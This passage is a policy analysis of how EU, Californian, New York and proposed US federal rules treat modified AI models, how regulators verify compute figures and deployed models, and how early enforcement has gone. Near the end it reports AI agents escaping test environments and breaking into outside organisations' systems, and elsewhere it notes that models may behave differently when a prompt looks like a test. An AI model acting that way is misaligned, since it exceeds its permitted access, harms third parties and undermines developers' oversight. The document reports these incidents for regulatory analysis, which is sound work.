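The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model once pre-training begins, before or after release, as part of the same life cycle. This includes work others do on the developer's behalf. The Commission found it hard to draw a narrower boundary because developers so often distil, compress and merge their own models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the compute test for a new model applies only when an outsider modifies the model.

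A developer could therefore spend more on reinforcement learning than it spent on pre-training and still have the same model. The developer must still keep the documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy to new data and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks. But a developer that silently replaces the weights behind an unchanged product name doesn't have to submit a new notification just because the weights are different. The AI Office expects developers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, but it receives the technical documentation only on request.

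The rule also affects deadlines. A model that was on the EU market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply, and it keeps that deadline throughout its life cycle. A company that released a model in July 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026 still has until then, while a competitor that released a newly pre-trained model in September 2025 had to comply at once.

It is less clear whether a small model that a developer distils from its own large one counts as a new model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary, which suggests that the two could count as one model. But a separate large pre-training run for the small model would seem to start a new life cycle.

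Under California's SB 53, a large developer's own safety framework sets out when an update is substantial enough to need a new transparency report. If a framework set the standard at a 10-point rise on a hacking test, three updates that each raised the score by 8 points would add 24 points without a new report, unless the framework required the developer to count them together. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what standard they use.

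### A third of the original compute

The EU applies a different test to outside parties that change the model, which the guidelines call downstream modifiers. A modifier takes on a provider's duties only if its work causes a "significant change" in how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission borrowed the idea from its handbook on product rules, under which an overhauled product may count as new if the overhaul was meant to change its performance, purpose or type.

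Because a significant change is hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative criterion: the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the hypothetical model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the hospital fine-tunes its copy on 100 million tokens, it uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

This is less than 0.001% of the original total, and it would cost about $300 at the chip price assumed earlier. To reach the threshold, the hospital would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $15 million. Even heavy reinforcement learning might not be enough. The run described in the previous section, in which the model generated 10 trillion tokens and trained on the best trillion, would use about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, or 29% of the original.

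For ordinary further training, the number of parameters cancels out:

6 × N × (new tokens) > ⅓ × 6 × N × (original tokens)

A modifier crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage. However, the threshold still depends on how much data the original developer used. The guidelines' annex includes a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and one with 2.6 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion. A company that trained each on another 5 trillion tokens would cross the threshold for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

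A modifier often doesn't know the original model's training compute. If it can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The table applies this rule to the hypothetical model and its mixture-of-experts version.

| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the compute | Line if it doesn't |
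|---|---|---|
| Dense version, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (1.4 trillion tokens) |
| Mixture-of-experts version, 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (140 billion tokens) |
| The same version, if the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (14 trillion tokens) |

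In the second row, a modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute crosses the threshold with a thirty-sixth of the training that a modifier that knows it would need. A developer that keeps its compute secret can make it much easier for other companies to become providers by accident. Designation reverses the effect, because the substitute threshold is then higher than the real one.

The 2025 text still appears to be current. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the date July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but reports no change to the rule on modifications. The substitute figures could still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary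 legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed reviewing the compute threshold as a priority for the year. If the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold tenfold, the substitute for systemic-risk models would also rise tenfold.

### What a modifier has to do

A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to make it a new model has limited duties. It must document its own changes, including new sources of training data, and its copyright policy and public data summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

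The duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, including testing. The guidelines don't expressly limit these duties to the modification, and such a limit would make little sense for testing, because any dangerous abilities would come from the original and new training together.

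The original developer remains responsible for the model it released. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that both the original developer and the company that modifies the model may need to comply.

It can be unclear who modified a model. If the hospital uploads its records to the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, so it might treat the developer as the modifier. The change would then be part of the life cycle of the developer's model, and the one-third line would not apply. If the hospital instead downloaded the weights and trained them on the same records, the hospital would be the modifier, even if the resulting model were identical.

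### Cheap changes with large effects

The Commission set the line high because it expected a modification of that size to justify the extra duties. So much training would probably involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and the original developer could not reasonably foresee how it would affect systemic risk. The Commission thought few modifications would meet the criterion in 2025, but more might as companies used more compute on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. A Commission spokesperson also said that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

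This protects the hospital, but it also protects a company that spends the same $300 training the model to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. The company may not have made the model more capable, but it has made its abilities easier to misuse. This could be a significant change in systemic risk under the wording of the main test, even though it falls far short of the compute criterion.

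The guidelines leave some room to treat this company as a provider, since the criterion is only indicative and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. But the guidelines say that a model below 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally be general-purpose, and they say nothing similar about modifications below the one-third line. The Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing that line. A company that had relied on the FAQ would have a reasonable defence against a fine.

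The original developer has to deal with some of this risk. If it can foresee modifications below the line, it should presumably consider them in its own risk assessment. Before release, it could spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning its model in harmful ways to see what happens. It could not try every data set, though, and finding a problem would not give it control over copies people had already downloaded.

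A regulator could instead compare the model's behaviour before and after a modification. A test of dangerous abilities and refusals might identify the $300 change immediately, but every hospital would need to run the test to find out whether the law applied to it. A rule against deliberately removing safeguards would be narrower and would not cover the hospital. But the regulator would have to prove intent, and the people most likely to break the rule could publish their versions anonymously.

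### Several modifiers

The one-third line is also hard to apply when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose company A trains the hypothetical model, and B, C and D each add 1 × 10^25 FLOP of training before passing it on.

| Company | Its training as a share of the model it received | All added training as a share of A's original |
|---|---|---|
| B | 28% | 28% |
| C | 22% | 56% |
| D | 18% | 83% |

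If each company compares its own work with the model it received, none of them crosses the threshold, even though B, C and D together supplied nearly half the final model's compute. If the additions count together, C becomes a provider. But C can calculate the total only if B tells it how much training B did, and the guidelines don't require B to document this because B isn't a provider. The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't cover chains of modifications.

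An update by A can cause a similar problem. Suppose B adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the January version, equal to 56% of that version's training compute. A then spends another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on its own copy, bringing A's total to 10^26. B's work is only 20% of that. Since the Commission treats A's versions as one model, B might argue that its share should be measured against the larger total. The compute of the version B started from would be a more sensible baseline.

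Merging models can produce a highly trained model with almost no new computation. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and two companies each fine-tuned a copy with another 1.5 × 10^24, or 19% of the original. A start-up then averages the two sets of weights, which takes only a few operations per weight. The guidelines count the compute used to produce all the combined weights toward the systemic-risk threshold. Counting the shared base once gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the merged model is above the threshold although neither fine-tuned model was.

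The guidelines don't make clear whether the start-up is responsible for the resulting model. If only the averaging counts as the start-up's modification, the compute used is far below the one-third threshold. If the two rounds of fine-tuning also count, the total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 38% of the base model's compute, and the start-up is the provider of a systemic-risk model.

### SB 1047 and distilled models

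California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold, counting a fine-tuned version of a covered model as newly covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. At the chip price assumed earlier, that many operations would cost $37.5 million, so the cost condition would have mattered only if the price of chip time fell by almost three-quarters. One draft had imposed several duties, including being able to shut a model down, only on developers of what the California Legislature called "nonderivative" covered models.

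A fixed line is easier to apply, because a modifier that knows the original is a covered model needs only its own records. It also becomes stricter as models grow. A line of 3 × 10^25 operations is about 30% of the original compute for a model trained with just over 10^26, but only 6% for one the size of Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The EU line for a model that size would be about 1.7 × 10^26.

None of these lines works well for distillation, which trains a separate model and leaves the original weights unchanged. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, as Maldonado notes, but the state dropped the clause when it aligned the law with California's. In the earlier example, the student model's own training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and its teacher's took 3.6 × 10^26. A rule based on ancestry could cover the student because of its teacher. The current New York and California laws cover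 it only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

The old clause would have covered some capable small models, but officials would have needed to prove where the training data came from. They might have found in a developer's API records that one customer had requested billions of tokens of answers. They would have had more trouble deciding what to do about a company that had collected chatbot text from the open web without knowing which model wrote it.

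The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If the developer in the earlier example published its data set, the student's total would fall from 2.6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. But publishing would give competitors 5 trillion tokens of useful training data, which might be enough to deter the developer.

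### Light changes under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no separate threshold for people who modify an existing model. Whether someone who slightly changes a covered model becomes a frontier developer depends on two of the bill's definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power to train it.

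Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue fine-tunes someone else's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model for a few hundred dollars. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, argued that the bank would have no duties because it had not itself used 10^26 operations. A reader disagreed, asking why the original training run would not count toward the fine-tuner's total when the definition expressly includes it. The Future of Privacy Forum also says the threshold counts initial training and later modifications together, but this doesn't settle whether one company must count another's computation.

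The newsletter's reading is better. The rule about the original run determines whether the model is a frontier model, and the bank's version may well be one. But to be a frontier developer, the bank must also have used the required computing power itself, and it used almost none. The reader's interpretation would turn every company that fine-tuned a frontier model into a frontier developer, and the bank's revenue would make it a large one, which must publish a safety framework. That would be a strange result for an act whose findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

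This reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is arguably a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer and nobody has to publish a report.

The newsletter also raised the concern that the original developer might have to report strangers' modifications. It proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted text doesn't include it. The risk seems small, because the duty applies when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and the original developer doesn't deploy a stranger's copy. The concern could matter for fine-tuning through an API, where the developer runs the customer's version on its own servers.

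A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own models would probably have to publish a report if it released a substantially modified version of a rival's frontier model. The bank could release the same version without a report.

The table compares when a company that modifies someone else's model would have taken on a developer's duties. It assumes the company has trained no frontier model of its own.

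| Modification | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP added to a 2 × 10^26 model | No | No | Probably not |
| 4 × 10^25 added to the 3.6 × 10^25 model | Yes | No, the original was not covered | No |
| 5 × 10^25 added to a 2 × 10^26 model | No, only 25% | Yes | Probably not |
| 1.2 × 10^26 added to a 2 × 10^26 model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California may clarify its wording after the Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the department must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A sentence limiting each company's total to the compute it used itself would reassure the bank. The legislature would also have to decide which of the two companies in the 1.1 × 10^26 example should be responsible for the combined model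 in order to close the gap between them.

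## What can be checked once a model is in service

Once a regulator knows which company is responsible for a model, it has to check whether that company followed the law. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API. It has declared 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, assessed the model for dangerous abilities, published a description of its safeguards and reported no incidents. Anyone with an account can query the model, but the developer holds most of the evidence behind these claims.

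In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including figures for compute and evaluation results.

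### The declared training compute

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU threshold, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary testing all lacked an independent way to check a developer's compute figure. However, cloud companies bill by the hour and already keep useful records of which chips a customer rented, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew.

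If our developer rented its chips, the bill would show 25 million chip-hours, or 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds. The regulator would still have to estimate how fast the chips ran, since they spend much of their time waiting for data.

| Average speed of each chip | Implied training compute |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^14 operations per second | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4 × 10^14 (what the developer claims) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
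| 6 × 10^14 | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^15 (roughly an Nvidia H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic) | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 × 10^15 (roughly its peak in 8-bit arithmetic) | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

The bill alone shows that the model is above the EU threshold, because the total could be under 10^25 only if the chips had averaged about a tenth of their 16-bit peak speed or less. It also shows that a 16-bit run could not have reached the American threshold of 10^26. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic, the regulator would need the training logs to rule out a total above the American threshold.

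A developer could try to hide the run by splitting it equally among, say, four cloud companies. Each would see about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and somebody would have to combine their records to find the total. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

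The regulator would also have to know that the chips were training a model rather than, for example, simulating the climate. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. If training runs are rare, even a classifier that accurate could wrongly flag more jobs than it correctly identifies. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the classifier misjudges 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would find 95 of the training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

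Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip in the invented cluster draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster uses about 670,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 a day. An electricity meter would easily reveal a cluster of this size, but not what it was computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that monitors have to distinguish training from inference, ideally without being too invasive. This is a practical problem for any data centre that trains one model while serving customers with another.

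A meter on the chip would provide the most direct evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a determined owner might be able to falsify the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started in January 2027, regulators could begin to rely on the meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

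Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores also provide a rough check. If the true total were 3.6 × 10^25, an estimate off by the average factor of 2.2 would be either 1.6 × 10^25 or 7.9 × 10^25. Such an estimate could expose a developer that declared 3 × 10^24. It would not show that a developer declaring 9 × 10^24 had used 1.5 × 10^25, which is the kind of understatement that would benefit a developer.

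Invoices and training logs are probably good enough for the laws now in force, provided a regulator can demand them and punish false answers. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not directly apply to rules based on legal liability or company reports. Such monitoring matters more for a treaty between rival governments, where neither side can subpoena the other's records.

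### Which model the service runs

A company could assess one model and then serve another under the same name. For example, it might compress the weights to save money, or release an update that stops the model from refusing some requests.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester runs the original weights on a trusted computer and collects several answers to each of a set of prompts, then collects answers to the same prompts from the service. Individual answers will differ even if the models are identical, because a model chooses its words partly at random. The test therefore compares the two collections as a whole:

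difference = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, the difference is 0.12. To find out whether that could be chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. If random groups almost never differ by as much as 0.12, the service is probably running something else.

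In trials on deliberately altered models, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time with about ten answers per prompt. The researchers then applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest services would flag one or two out of 31, so chance doesn't explain the result. But compression or an error in the service's software can also change the answers, so a difference doesn't prove fraud or danger.

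Cai and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that tests relying only on a model's text struggle to detect subtle changes, or a service that substitutes another model for only some requests. By the formula above, if a service sends a tenth of its requests to a different model, the expected difference is a hundredth of what it would be if it sent all of them, so the tester needs far more answers to detect it. The probabilities a model assigns to each token give stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

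Resellers of closed models appear to be a bigger problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested three of the services in depth, and about 46% of the model identity tests failed. Three services are too few to estimate a rate for the whole market, and the models' developers did not run these services.

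A closed model is harder for a regulator to check because there are no published weights to compare it with. The regulator could record a large set of answers while assessing the model and repeat the prompts later. If the answers had changed, it would have to ask why, because developers may update their models.

A cryptographic hash would show more clearly whether the model in service is the one that was assessed. The hash is a short code calculated from the weights file, and changing a single weight changes the code. The developer could file the hash when it assesses the model and log the hash of whatever it loads onto its servers. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can sign a statement of which model it is running, so that a customer or regulator needn't rely on the company's word. This would prove that the weights were unchanged, but not that the filters and instructions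 around them were.

### Safeguards and the conduct behind them

A tester with an ordinary account can find out whether the service answers dangerous requests. If it refuses all 3,000 that she tries, she can say with 95% confidence that it would answer fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind. If it receives a million such requests a year, it could still answer up to about 1,000 of them. She also learns little about requests worded in ways she didn't think of, and a model can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

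A tester who can only send requests to the model can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the stolen model would run without the filter. The tester also can't find out whether the developer ran the tests described in its framework. The table shows what each further kind of access would let the tester check.

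| Access | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | How the complete service responds | Whether the model or a filter produced a refusal |
| The model without its filters | What the model itself can and will do | How well the filters work against real users |
| The weights | Whether cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals; whether the hash matches | How well the developer guards the file |
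| Usage logs | What customers and agents actually did | Anything the developer didn't record |
| Internal documents and staff | Who approved a release, what tests they had seen, who can copy the weights | Whether the tests were any good |

A regulator needs the last two rows of the table to check most of the duties in the American laws, because a safety framework is largely a set of promises about how the company will behave. If a company promises in its framework that two people must approve every copy of the weights, an auditor could pick 20 copies from the server's records and check that each has both approvals.

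The records have to exist, though, and they should date from the events they describe. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late. An approval log that the company reconstructs a year later, after an auditor asks for it, is much weaker evidence.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would give auditors timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. To protect its secrets, the developer could make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Without notes, an auditor would find it hard to compare a log from March with one from September. The House bill is stricter about limits on the licensed verifiers who would oversee the largest companies. Security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier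 would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

### Incidents nobody reported

To tell whether a developer should have reported an incident, the regulator needs to know what counts as one. The definitions differ more than their similar names suggest.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days for an initial report under the voluntary code of practice |
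| California, SB 53 | Theft or alteration of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | The same list, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

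New York and Illinois also allow 72 hours. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies files, much as happened at Hugging Face in July. Nobody is injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. Under SB 53, the developer would probably have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls. Under the federal bill, the incident would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill's definitions don't explain that term. The EU's main definition covers the incident only if the harm was serious enough, but the code of practice has a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

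The bill's 72-hour deadline also depends on what the developer knows, since it runs from when the developer learns facts that give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer that rarely examines its agents' logs may have nothing to report, while a more careful competitor files five reports and looks worse. A regulator should therefore check how a company looks for incidents, as well as how many it reports.

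The victim of an incident may know about it before the developer does. SB 53 and the federal bill both let members of the public report incidents. But under the federal bill, the Commerce Department must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. It could therefore miss the best independent evidence of an incident the developer kept quiet about.

### The AI Office's powers

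Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. One of these, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is to demand documents and information, and the Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

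If the information isn't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must give access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which seems broad enough to include the weights. The article has no provision for interviewing staff or searching offices, so to check a provider's internal conduct, the Commission depends heavily on the documents it requests.

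Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a shortage of evaluators would delay this remedy as well.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. If an evaluation took four people three months, the unit could complete 36 a year, provided that all staff worked only on evaluations and took no leave. That would perhaps be enough to examine once each of the 33 models that Epoch had placed at or above the EU threshold by mid-2025, but not every later update, and it would leave no time for smaller models. Outside experts could add capacity if the Commission can find people who don't also work for the developers.

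### Private auditors

The American approach relies more on auditors that developers hire, as Illinois will require from 2028. A federal draft from June 2026 built on the Illinois requirement, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

Under the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, every large frontier developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. This audit can't do much about a bad framework, because a developer that promised to run one easy hacking test a year, and did, would pass.

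"Very large" developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were adequate. The June draft would have required licensed auditors for all large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but the July bill requires them only for very large developers.

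The verifier would have to judge whether a model's precautions meet the bill's standard, which is that they ensure the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree that a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping to cause a disaster and still disagree about whether its medical research justified that risk. The standard would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

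The case for private verifiers is that they may be able to hire experts and change their methods faster than a government agency. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and campaigns for this approach, argues that AI changes too fast for a legislature to write a single testing method into law. Under the bill, verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. OpenAI also supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

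But the verifiers would be competing for customers who might prefer a lenient one. If six very large developers were split evenly among three verifiers, a verifier that failed one client's safety plan could lose half its income when the contract ended. The bill would prohibit yearly auditors and developers from holding financial stakes in each other, and payment couldn't depend on the result, but a developer could still choose a more lenient auditor the next year.

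The bill has better protections for the licensed verifiers. They would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry. They would also send each finished report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it might also encourage them to write long lists of minor recommendations, mainly to protect themselves.

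IAPP reports that the June draft also included a liability shield for verifiers. Few firms might accept the risk of a lawsuit after a catastrophe without a shield, but having one would leave them with less to lose from careless work, so the threat to their licence would matter more.

Too few verifiers might be as much of a problem as biased ones. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the plan to a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. It acknowledges that the bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year. It reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models. That would remove the problem of who pays the inspector, but the government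 would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

As a compromise, the agency could assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fee itself. The developer would still pay, but it couldn't reward leniency with another contract. New York legislators have proposed a more conventional arrangement. The New York State Senate's copy of their bill on third-party verification defines a verifier as someone a large developer hires to check whether the developer follows its own framework, and excludes affiliates of such developers. By itself, that definition would allow a verifier to earn most of its income from advising the companies it checks.

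### Employees and customers

An employee may know that a test never happened, or that a manager told staff not to call something an incident. People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, can report violations to the AI Office through an online tool. They can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, as Help Net Security explains in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

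Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints. A travel agency whose chatbot runs on a rented model, for example, could complain that the developer had withheld technical documentation. It must explain its case and attach what evidence it can. It can't complain anonymously, which might deter a company that depends on the developer for its main product. The complaints tool for the general public isn't anonymous either, and it doesn't cover model providers' duties.

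California relies more on legal protection. SB 53 bans retaliation against safety staff and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. An accountant who noticed that the compute figures were wrong would probably not be covered, since assessing safety risks isn't part of her job. She could still be very useful to a regulator. If she told the AI Office which cluster the developer had left out of its declared total, the office could ask for that cluster's records by name.

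## What enforcement has done so far

By December 2026, the AI Office had requested information from dozens of companies, and a US export-control directive had led Anthropic to suspend two models. A watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, and California had sued OpenAI under older laws. The claims against OpenAI are allegations, and a request for information doesn't imply that a company did anything wrong.

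### The first questions from Brussels

For a year before it could fine anyone, the AI Office relied on meetings with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers where dialogues are not sufficient. The office first used those powers in late August 2026.

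Accounts differ on the date of the requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives August 24, while a law firm's note on Mondaq gives August 29. The later date can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, discussed the Commission's goals in a LinkedIn post on the weekend of August 29, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and the later date may have come from that post.

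It was also unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, used much the same phrase when he declined to name the recipients, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In some EU procedures, a company may ignore a "simple" request. According to the note on Mondaq, this applies to certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, although a company that chooses to answer can still be fined for a misleading reply.

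The requests to model providers had a different legal basis. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require providers to produce documents, and ignoring such a request can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the note on Mondaq. The Commission's page lists requests for information among its enforcement powers, separately from the dialogues. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen had said that requests would "become mandatory" in August, Agence Europe reported. The companies therefore almost certainly had to answer, whatever the letter was called.

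The Commission sent two sets of questions.

| | Safety and security | Copyright and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Developers of the most advanced models | Companies that had not published a summary of their training data |
| Main questions | How they protect models from theft; what access they give outside evaluators; how they monitor models after release | How they comply with EU copyright rules; what data they used for training |
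| Duties concerned | Article 55, for systemic-risk models | Article 53, for all general-purpose models |

Regnier said that more than 30 companies had received questions, counting the safety and copyright sets together, though some reports give that figure for copyright alone. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. Her figures add up to roughly Regnier's total, so "more than 30" probably covers all the recipients. She confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

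The safety questions went beyond what a tester with an ordinary account could find out. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the press coverage, reports that the office asked about physical safeguards and protection against theft by people and by other AI systems. The office also asked what developers had done about outside evaluators' safety recommendations, which is useful to know because an outside test does little good if the developer ignores the result. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how to carry out outside evaluations, which should make the next round of answers easier to compare.

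Some developers received no request because the Commission had already held close discussions with them. According to the note on Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had stayed out of the informal dialogues. This gives companies a good reason to take part. But a company could use the meetings to postpone formal questions, and outsiders could not tell whether it was making progress.

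### What the companies didn't know

The office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday, November 6, about ten weeks after the first requests. Virkkunen announced this in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office was still analysing the August replies when it asked how many times the companies' agents had escaped from test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

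In July, OpenAI acknowledged the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and had no overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

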